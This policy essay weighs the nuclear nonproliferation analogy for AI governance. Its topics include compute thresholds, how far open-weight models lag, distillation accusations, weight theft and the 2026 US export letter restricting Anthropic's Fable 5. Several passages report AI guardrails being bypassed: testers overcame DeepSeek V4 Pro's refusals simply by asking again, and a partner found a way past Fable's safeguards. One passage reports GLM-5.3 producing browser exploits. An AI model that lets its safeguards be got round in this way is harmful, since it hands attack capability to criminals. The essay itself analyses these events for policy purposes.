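|---|---|---|---|
| Export licences and suppliers' lists | Keep sensitive equipment from unapproved buyers | Export licences for advanced chips and the machines that make them | In use, led by the United States; a broad suppliers' group is a proposal |
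| Accounts of plutonium and uranium | Show whether any is missing | A registry of advanced chips with location checks | Proposal |
| Inspectors, seals and cameras | Check declared plants | Audits of large data centres by an international agency | Proposal |
| Satellite images and environmental samples | Find hidden plants | Satellite images of large data centres | Partial; nothing resembles environmental samples |
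| Secret designs and vetted staff | Keep weapon know-how from spreading | Security for model weights and research | Partial; standards vary by company |
| Help with peaceful nuclear energy | Rewards countries that accept limits | Shared access to models and compute | Proposal |
| Safety licences for reactors | Prevent accidents | Testing before release | Partial; rules vary by country |
| A known quantity of material needed for a bomb | Tells inspectors how much loss matters | **None**; training compute is a rough substitute | No agreed measure of dangerous capability |
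| Seismic detection of weapon tests | Reveals a new weapon | **None** | A developer can test a model unseen |
| Removal or dilution of weapons material | Undoes some of the spread | **None** for released weights | Nobody can recall the copies |

The most serious problem for anyone who wants an AI inspectorate may be that there is no standard quantity for measuring an AI model's danger. The IAEA assumes that a state might make a bomb from about eight kilograms of plutonium, and an inspector with good instruments can tell whether that much is missing. Regulators can use compute thresholds to decide which AI models to examine, but two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in capability.

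An agency could instead test abilities directly, but it would need more skilled inspectors. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that inspectors can verify nuclear material without being as capable as the people they inspect, but need to be that capable to check what an AI system can do. An official can weigh plutonium without knowing how to design a warhead. To find out whether a model can break into a bank or help make a virus, the agency would need people or AI systems good enough to recognise success and to draw out abilities that a casual test would miss. It would have to compete for them with the companies it inspected.

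Researchers also disagree about how easily inspectors could find data centres or chips that a government had hidden. Hendrycks and colleagues say satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres. Sastry and colleagues, in Hatz's account, warn that chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive. Both could be right, since a few thousand chips in an ordinary warehouse are much easier to hide than a data centre that draws as much power as a city. Sastry and colleagues add that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. Once a developer has published a powerful model, a group wanting to misuse it needs only enough chips to run it.

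## Does AI spread the way weapons do?

Chip controls work as long as getting a dangerous model takes a great many chips. Nuclear controls depend on a similar condition, which has held for eighty years because a bomb still takes enough plutonium or enriched uranium for inspectors to track. For AI, the condition still holds for some purposes but is already failing for others.

### The scarce ingredient

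Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel. A cartel works only if its members control something that outsiders cannot get without them. Plutonium and enriched uranium qualify, but in their view nothing in AI does. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly moved advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale, Chinese companies have strong commercial reasons to learn to make their own, and better algorithms let developers do more with the chips they have. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that export controls on AI provide some time before rivals catch up, and that the useful question is how to use that time.

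The best reply is the narrow supply chain that Belfield describes, which would let regulators concentrate on five to ten very large companies. This is a good answer about the supply of chips today, but it does not settle how many chips a given capability will require in three years.

Helen Toner's 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* draws a distinction that resolves much of this dispute. A government may want to limit who can build the most capable models of the day, which Toner calls a frontier target. Or it may want to keep a particular ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, away from criminals and terrorists, which is a fixed-capability target. Each year's best model costs more to train than the previous year's, so few organisations can compete at the frontier. But once somebody has reached a given level of capability, the cost of reaching it again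 falls quickly. Terrorism is a fixed-capability problem, because a model that can help make smallpox is no less dangerous once better models exist.

Toner asks readers to imagine that bomb-makers needed less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch the mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would become more intrusive and less effective over time.

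### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that a dangerous ability first appears in a model that took 10^26 operations to train, the threshold President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used for models that might threaten national security. If each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 operations per second and training lasts 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, each chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations, and the developer needs about 32,000 chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips would cost nearly a billion dollars, and the seller would notice such a large purchase.

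If better methods reduce the compute needed for the same ability threefold each year, the requirement after three years is 27 times smaller, or about 1,200 chips. The answer depends heavily on the assumed rate:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips at first | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 32,000 | 16,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Threefold | 32,000 | 10,700 | 3,600 | 1,200 |
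| Tenfold | 32,000 | 3,200 | 320 | 32 |

Judging by recent models, threefold may be too slow. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, lists models' estimated training compute and their scores on its combined capability index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150 with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 operations. Kimi K2.5, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in January 2026, scored 148 with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24. It came less than six months later and used about one eleventh of the compute. The same saving would cut the 32,000 chips in the example to about 2,800.

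One pair of models is not enough to establish a yearly rate. Epoch AI marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative, and Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Moonshot of training on their models' answers, so some of the saving may depend on those companies' work. But even if the number of chips needed fell tenfold a year, much slower than this pair implies, 32,000 chips would shrink to 32 in three years. An export office that might keep track of 32,000 chips in one place would have little chance of finding 32.

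Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match frontier performance within a year. Chips still limit how many copies someone can run at once, which matters to an army or a large company. Toner likewise thinks export controls are useless against a person with eight chips in a basement, but could realistically limit who can assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips that a frontier developer may use.

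### A technology with many uses

Nuclear inspectors have an advantage because much of the work of making a bomb has little to do with running a power station. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that a country can run reactors on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries that build on this separation. The separation is less clear than the article suggests, because France reprocesses civilian fuel and the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material. Still, civilian and military nuclear work can be partly separated, whereas an AI model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software does the same work whether the hospital or a blackmailer asked for it.

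Horowitz and Kahn's first objection to the nuclear comparison is that AI is a general-purpose technology. It has uses in every part of the economy, and most military uses will be things like logistics and decision support. They accept that AI might help people make weapons of mass destruction, but point out that having more physics PhDs also helps, and nobody regulates advanced degrees as weapons. A defender of the analogy could reply that a PhD takes years to earn and produces one physicist, whereas copying a model's weights takes minutes, and anyone with the hardware can then run them. AI's generality means that restricting it would sacrifice more benefits, but it doesn't make the dangerous uses any safer.

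They also argue that the strategic value of nuclear weapons is binary, since even an old, crude bomb changes how other countries treat its owner, while AI's value rises gradually with performance. The 2026 tests of hacking ability support them only in part. In July the British and American government testing bodies examined Kimi K3, Moonshot's new open-weight model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one test in which models attacked 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The strongest models became able to run any code they liked, the most serious outcome, in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, however, the difference was one of degree, with Kimi K3 reaching step 17 of 32 on average and the best American models reaching 28.5. AI as a whole may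 improve smoothly while a particular ability goes from absent to useful between two models.

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, criticise a different part of the analogy, the use of compute as a measure of danger. They argue that Washington never defined the harm it wanted to prevent, and regulated chips and training runs because officials could count them. As a result, the rules change easily. When the Commerce Department withdrew the diffusion rule in 2025, it cited burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy, and hardly discussed which weapons the rule might have prevented. The approach also creates a false sense of security, because no plausible limit on frontier training would restrict some small models and specialised datasets with military uses. Ukraine's armed forces use targeting models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on hardware roughly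 14 times less powerful than a leading Nvidia chip. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, is designed to train software to recognise radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers.

Gupta and Reddie would instead define AI weaponisation by intent and demonstrated ability, and would test models on regularly updated tasks that resemble real attacks. This approach would cover small systems that are dangerous without also covering large ones that are harmless.

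One reply is that the two sides are describing different dangers. One is AI that improves weapons armies already have, such as a drone that recognises ships. The other, which people who worry about proliferation mostly fear, is a general model that gives an amateur the abilities of an expert. Those abilities have so far tended to appear first in the largest and most expensive models, so compute is a fair way to choose which new models to examine first, but a poor guide to what will still be dangerous a year later. Testing abilities directly is better in principle, but it can only happen once the model exists, and inspectors cannot stop a finished model at a port.

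### Visibility and recall

Large data centres, like nuclear plants, are hard to hide, but the steps after training are much less visible. Someone can remove a model's guardrails or adapt it to a new task on a few rented machines.

Gibbons urges caution about the nuclear comparisons now made throughout American government. A congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI in 2024, and the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" the next year. In her account, an American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and millions of people may die as a direct result. The head of an AI company may also decide more or less alone to release a model, but the harm comes later, when other people use it for their own purposes. She cites LaRoche and Panda's observation that releasing a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve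 has no parallel with nuclear weapons.

Gibbons does find the analogy useful as a warning against leaving such a large decision to one person. A supporter of the analogy could go further and argue that she chose the wrong nuclear decision for comparison, because an executive who publishes a model resembles an exporter more than a president with launch codes. Nonproliferation policy has always focused largely on exporters, who also cause harm only through what their customers do, as the A. Q. Khan network did. This is a decent defence of export rules, but inspectors can seal or remove centrifuges that reach the wrong buyer, and nobody can do that with published weights.

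### How far behind are open-weight models?

If open-weight models will eventually match every closed model, how long they take matters a great deal. The newest measurement is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026), which uses a general index of capability that keeps the same scale over time. For each major open-weight model, Raschka, an AI researcher, measured the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

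On this measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The gap widens daily until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best on 3 December, when it was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The figures do not show the gap narrowing steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

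Other groups measured different things and mostly found longer gaps. Epoch AI averaged the lag on its own index over the first months of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measured the gap by the length of tasks that models can complete. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 hacking exercises and several simulated networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combined hacking tests into an index for Epoch AI. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on a broad set of tests.

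| Measured by | When (2026) | What | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December | General ability, best open model | 93 days; 64 at release |
| Raschka | December | General ability, best American open model | 177 days; 175 at release |
| Mozilla | September | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | May | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Barry | October | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
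| UK AISI | July | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months; 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| CAISI | April | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |

The measured gap depends as much on the test as on the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind on the American tests but only five on the British hacking exercises. All of these figures compare public models. Leading laboratories use some models internally before releasing them and never release others, so open-weight models are further behind the best existing AI than any of these figures. The hacking rows, where the delay is roughly half a year, are the relevant ones for someone deciding when to patch a power station's software. UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions from its results about other abilities, such as biology.

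### The channels of spread

**Open release** is the simplest channel, and people have good reasons to use open-weight models. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to anybody, a company can build on one without fearing that the supplier will withdraw it, and researchers can look inside it. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Guardrails on these models offer little protection. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused UK AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. Such models are also cheap. UK AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

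When people access a model remotely, its developer can still act against misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company found and disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse.

**Theft of weights** would give a thief the whole model at once, including any capabilities the developer thought too dangerous to sell. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. In the best-known leak so far, somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online in March 2023, about a week after Meta offered it to approved researchers. The theft of a current frontier model by an intelligence service would be far more serious, and might never become public, since neither the thief nor the victim would have much reason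 to announce it. Theft is also the channel that most resembles nuclear espionage, and the traditional safeguards of guards, vetting and compartmentalized access suit it fairly well.

**Distillation** caused the most public dispute of 2026. On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of what it called industrial-scale campaigns to extract its Claude models' abilities, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic said the three companies had generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, TechInformed reported, and the companies had not replied when that article appeared. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest such campaign it had found.

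The US government then took up the complaint. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese firms: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to Caixin Global (2026), the agencies claimed that these firms had taken billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the core of the firms' strategy and said Beijing was "likely" aware of it. At the end of the month OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation, according to Ruberry (2026).

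Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the state-run Global Times that distillation is a common technique across the industry and called the complaints an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). He has a point about the technique, which American developers also use to make small models out of large ones. The American laboratories have themselves trained on a great deal of writing without its owners' agreement. But common practice does not explain thousands of accounts under false names, if Anthropic's count is right. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reported that Beijing threatened countermeasures if Washington tried to constrain Chinese models.

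It is harder to establish how much distillation helped than whether it happened. Anthropic can see its own logs, so its figures for accounts and exchanges deserve some weight, though it competes with the companies it accuses. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that none of the disclosures measures how large a part distillation plays in Chinese AI as a whole. A few billion tokens is small compared with the trillions used in the first stage of training a large model. But distilled answers are most valuable later, when a developer teaches the model to reason, write code and use tools, and a modest number of good examples can help a lot.

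The founder of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reportedly barred researchers from distilling rival models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). If so, distillation saves time, but a company can reach the same capabilities without it. Just Security reports a view from the Brookings Institution that distillation may partly explain how Chinese laboratories come close to American ones with far less compute. The United States had about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI compute in late 2025 and China about 14 per cent.

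Distillation may also copy some abilities better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as a reason Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other tasks. This may be because American companies block many hacking requests, which leaves little on the subject to learn from. If so, guardrails on a closed model would slow the spread of dangerous abilities as well as their direct misuse.

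Stopping distillation altogether looks unlikely. A company can close suspicious accounts, but according to Martindale it is harder to stop people from buying others' recorded conversations with a model. Anthropic suggested to American lawmakers that they penalise the Chinese firms, some of which have investors and business in the United States. Lawfare described this as more promising, but noted that the administration had recently declined to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist. Measures against individual firms quickly become part of the wider trade relationship between the two countries.

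**Independent rediscovery** requires no contact with the original developer. Researchers publish many of their methods and change employers. Even if a company reveals nothing else about a new model, competitors learn that its capabilities are possible and where to spend their money. The Soviet Union learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb was possible but still had to find the uranium and build the reactors, whereas an AI developer with enough chips can start at once. Even perfect security and a complete ban on open release would therefore slow the spread of a capability without ending it.

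### What delay is worth

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued that controlling which systems exist and who gets them becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They urged governments to reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread. Toner turned this into an argument about timing. She calls the period between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". In that period, defenders know what criminals will soon be able to do and have time to prepare, for instance by helping power companies rework their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, or stockpiling protective equipment.

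Toner therefore rejects nonproliferation as a permanent aim but favours some of its methods as a way to gain time. Keeping the most capable new models closed for a while lengthens the buffer, and so does better forecasting, because defenders can start work before the capability arrives. She suspects that many people who call for AI nonproliferation want little more than this, although Hendrycks and colleagues do want to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely. She acknowledges that several threats could arrive at once, that the buffer could be too short for the work required, and that adaptation may not protect people from an AI system that escapes control.

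Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, are more suspicious of restriction. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that open-weight models follow closed ones so quickly that nonproliferation delays the spread of AI capabilities by a few months at most. To delay it longer, a government would have to license releases, restrict open weights and perhaps control what researchers publish, tightening the rules each time training became cheaper. They call such measures extraordinary when the measures target harms nobody has yet seen, burden people who did not cause those harms and bypass the normal legislative process. If the controls failed, a society that had relied on them would be unprepared.

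Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative is resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from attacks wherever they come from. Automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders used them too, often with better access to the systems under test, and software became more secure. They also recall that the US government once treated encryption software almost as a weapon, putting export controls on it and opening a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

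The encryption example makes Kapoor and Narayanan's case look somewhat stronger than it is, because encryption is mainly a defensive tool. The flaw-finding tools are a closer match, but they leave an attacker with the difficult job of exploiting the flaws, while recent models can do much of that job too. Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect an easy transition. They say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk, and that the American government has been slow to help them. They think nonproliferation appeals to officials partly because a president can restrict a few companies more easily than persuade thousands of institutions to replace old computers.

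Events in 2026 tested both arguments. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI placed about seven months ahead of the previous trend in hacking ability. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access through Project Glasswing to find and repair flaws. This was close to what Toner had recommended, though a private company arranged it. In August Z.ai released GLM-5.3 and said that it beat Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on one important hacking benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). By late September Anthropic was warning that GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos. Barry's broader index placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. Defenders thus had between four and about seven months, depending on the measure.

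In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could use published fixes for Firefox to produce attacks on users who had not yet received them. Firefox's makers publish corrected code before they ship the update, and from those corrections the model produced attacks for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. The attacks needed only a single click from the victim. Because the model's weights are public, keeping chips or closed models from an attacker would no longer prevent this. Shipping updates sooner after publishing the fix would help, and it is the sort of ordinary organisational change that Kapoor and Narayanan have in mind. But a few more months before GLM-5.3's release would also have helped if browser makers had used them to shorten the delay between fix and update.

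Governments have much less time to prepare for biological threats. Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer had already begun, because OpenAI had warned that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. In July, CAISI (2026) found that the guardrails of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it used for comparison. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can put checks on all of these without restricting AI models. DNA suppliers could screen more orders within months if a law required it, but developing new vaccines and building the factories to mass-produce them can take years, far longer than any gap in the table above.

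## Has the United States controlled AI models as it controls weapons?

The United States has used export law to keep AI from foreign rivals. It has controlled chips since 2022. It added controls on model weights in January 2025 and, in June 2026, restricted access to two models that people were already using, but neither of these later measures lasted.

### From chips to weights

In August 2022 the Commerce Department privately told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell its best AI chips to China or Russia. Such a notice, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation. That October the department published rules for the whole industry. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes private letters followed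 by public restrictions as a common sequence for chips and chipmaking equipment.

Under the published rules, a chip was controlled if its computing power and the speed of its links to other chips both reached set thresholds, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower links. A year later the Commerce Department changed the test so that slower links no longer exempted a chip. Companies can design around a published threshold, but they also know in advance what they may sell.

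The chip controls later became partly negotiable. In April 2025 the Commerce Department used another letter to stop sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. In August the Trump administration agreed to allow those sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, and in December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers for a 25 per cent share. Governments do not usually sell exemptions from nonproliferation rules. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, had not added a company to its blacklist since October 2025. This was the longest gap since 2008, although the bureau was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

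President Biden's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 put model weights on the control list for the first time. It covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It exempted published weights, as well as closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, because anyone could already download a stronger one. Developers would have needed a licence to send covered weights abroad, with exceptions for companies from close allies. The rule did not cover ordinary customers, who have only remote access to the models.

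Lawyers give different accounts of how the rule ended. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the Trump administration rescinded it, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers only to a policy of non-enforcement. Both accounts fit the Commerce Department's notice of 13 May 2025. In it, the department announced the rescission, promised to formalise it later in the Federal Register, and told its officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime. It also promised a replacement. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* suggested this might be anything from stricter worldwide licensing to controls aimed at chip smuggling in Southeast Asia. A year later, when officials wanted to keep a particular model from foreigners, they had no rule for models that they were willing to enforce.

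| | Chips | Model weights | Access to a running model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 2022 | January 2025 | 12 June 2026 |
| Legal form | Private letters, then public rules | Public rule | Private letter |
| What brought an item under control | Published measures of chip performance | 10^26 training operations, with exemptions | Two models by name; no stated measure |
| Who could not receive it without a licence | Buyers in China and some other countries | Most recipients outside a group of close allies | Foreign nationals everywhere |
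| Outcome | In force, with negotiated exceptions | Abandoned in May 2025 | Lifted on 30 June 2026 |

### A voluntary order

The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview pushed the administration towards acting on frontier models. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers may ask whether a model qualifies. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order includes a clause stating that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance of new models.

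Most of the remaining provisions concern defence against hackers. Agencies must strengthen their own systems, prosecutors must prioritise crimes involving the use of AI to break into computers, and the Treasury must set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can find software flaws and coordinate repairs. CSIS, a Washington think tank, concluded in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that the administration had considered licensing but still had little interest in regulating the industry.

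The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares covered models with sensors, lasers and other goods that have both civilian and military uses. Governments coordinate their controls on such goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting countries. The paper also identifies a gap in the order, because a major developer could decline to take part.

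Three days later the president signed a memorandum for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Its first priority is to get them the best models quickly, from several suppliers, under contracts that prevent a company from switching off a system they depend on. It also gives agencies 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to protect frontier models, including against "malicious distillation attacks". The government might share intelligence about hackers, help vet staff, test defences and improve security at data centres. Its technical support would be similar to what defence contractors receive. This is close to the information security that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed, though companies may refuse it.

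So in the first week of June the administration treated frontier models as valuable military technology that it should acquire quickly and guard well, but promised not to license them.

### The letter of 12 June

That promise mattered less than it seemed to, because the Commerce Department already had other powers. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public. This was a limited version of Mythos 5, a more capable model that the company supplied only to selected users because of its hacking ability. On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before it gave either model to any foreign national in any country, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

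According to Bloomberg (2026), the requirement would last until further notice, and the letter explained how to apply for a licence. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* highlighted the penalties. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models.

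The letter left Americans free to use both models, but they lost access too, because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone within hours. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check every user's nationality. An internet address shows roughly where somebody is, but a user in Ohio may be an Indian student and a user in Paris may be American. A single corporate account may also serve staff of twenty nationalities. Banks verify their customers' identities, and an AI company could presumably learn to do the same, but not in one Friday evening under threat of criminal charges for mistakes.

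The ban on foreign staff could also have made the security problem harder to solve. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, pointed out that some of the researchers best placed to fix a weakness in the models might be foreigners who could no longer use them. He also thought that, in the longer run, such a rule would make it difficult for American companies to recruit the foreign talent their lead depends on.

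### Two accounts of the danger

The government's account came mainly from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. As Rozenshtein relates it, a partner that both Anthropic and the government trusted had shown it could get past Fable's guardrails. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks compared what the weakness exposed to a working cyber weapon and described the export order as a reluctant last resort.

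Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave a House committee a more official version in July. Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House, he said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global quotes him as saying that the letter rested on the government's own assessment of the risk. He added that such assessments were the job of CAISI, the government's model-testing office.

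Anthropic disagreed on nearly every substantive point. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company described the weakness as narrow and said that it had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any trick. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable's guardrails, and none had found a method that broadly unlocked its hacking ability.

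Anthropic had never promised that nobody would find a way to bypass its guardrails, and it believes that no developer can yet make that impossible. It tried instead to make broad bypasses difficult and to catch them quickly, which was why it kept Fable customers' data for 30 days. It said that officials had offered only verbal evidence, and that if a weakness this narrow justified a recall, no developer could release a new frontier model.

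Both the government and Anthropic had interests to protect, and neither published enough for an outsider to judge between them. The government's best argument is that a small weakness in the guardrails may be a sign of a larger one, and officials could not determine in a weekend how much a determined attacker might obtain by exploiting it. Amazon, if it was the source, also had little reason to exaggerate a fault in a company it part-owned. Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 is harder to answer, because the administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

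An export control was an odd remedy on either account, because it applies only to foreigners, and a weakness in a model's guardrails is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one. The nationality rule would make more sense if the government feared that a rival was copying the model. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials were partly worried that a China-linked group had access to Mythos and might distil it. That report had a single source, and Anthropic said nobody had raised the matter with it.

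Hoefer, a lobbyist who works on AI policy, also asks how a government should decide which models to restrict. It could restrict a model only if the model adds risk, meaning that an adversary could not get the same help elsewhere, or it could restrict any model with a dangerous capability. Anthropic's point about GPT-5.5 is close to decisive under the first approach but irrelevant under the second. The second is easier to administer because an agency need not know what every other model can do. It also lets officials act without waiting for proof that a model is uniquely dangerous, by which time its capabilities may already have spread. But nearly every frontier model has some sensitive capability, so this approach could cover almost all of them.

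The diffusion rule had roughly accounted for added risk by exempting models weaker than the best open-weight one. Lutnick did not state in his letter which test he had applied. After Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, a permanent ban would have been hard to justify on grounds of added risk. A temporary ban could still have helped if defenders had used the time, although withdrawing both models also deprived them of a useful tool.

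Some critics doubted that the model was the real issue. Anthropic and the administration had been quarrelling for months about military uses of AI. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which a federal judge struck down in August, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the letter was another attempt to hurt a company the administration disliked. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this easier to believe by publicly celebrating the order. But an administration trying to ruin Anthropic would probably not have let the models back so soon.

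### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter relied on two legal provisions. One of them, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, allows officials to require a licence when they see an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Those services would want a model that finds software flaws. But Lutnick applied the requirement to all foreign nationals, including citizens of countries outside the provision's scope, such as Canada. Mayer Brown could find no precedent for using these grounds to impose a worldwide requirement.

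The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, concerns interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. This is probably the better legal basis for the government, because the section's example of an interim control is informing a person that a licence is required. However, the Act also sets up a process in which several departments identify the technologies that need controlling.

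On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice steps that they believed the law required. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), published by Rep. Liccardo's office, also asked for the technical evaluations and for the test that other models would have to pass. Kessler told the House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary. He said that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but need not approve "is informed" letters. His answer is reasonable for section 744.22 but less convincing for section 4817.

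Both provisions concern exports, so the government also had to show that letting somebody use a model exports it. Sending the weights to a computer in another country would clearly be an export. Under the regulations, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States is also treated as having exported it to that person's own country, which is called a "deemed export". This rule could plausibly cover an Anthropic engineer from India who works directly with the weights.

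By contrast, an ordinary user, such as a foreign student in Ohio, never sees the model's weights, design or source code. According to Harvard Law Review, the bureau explained in 2016 that a "release" must reveal the underlying technology, and that theoretical or potential access was not enough.

In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had also taken the view that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if they received no technology or source code. Companies relied on those opinions for years, and Mayer Brown found all three still on the bureau's website after the letter to Anthropic. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote use of controlled technology, but the bill had not become law by the time of the letter. Its supporters evidently thought the bureau lacked this power, though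 legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

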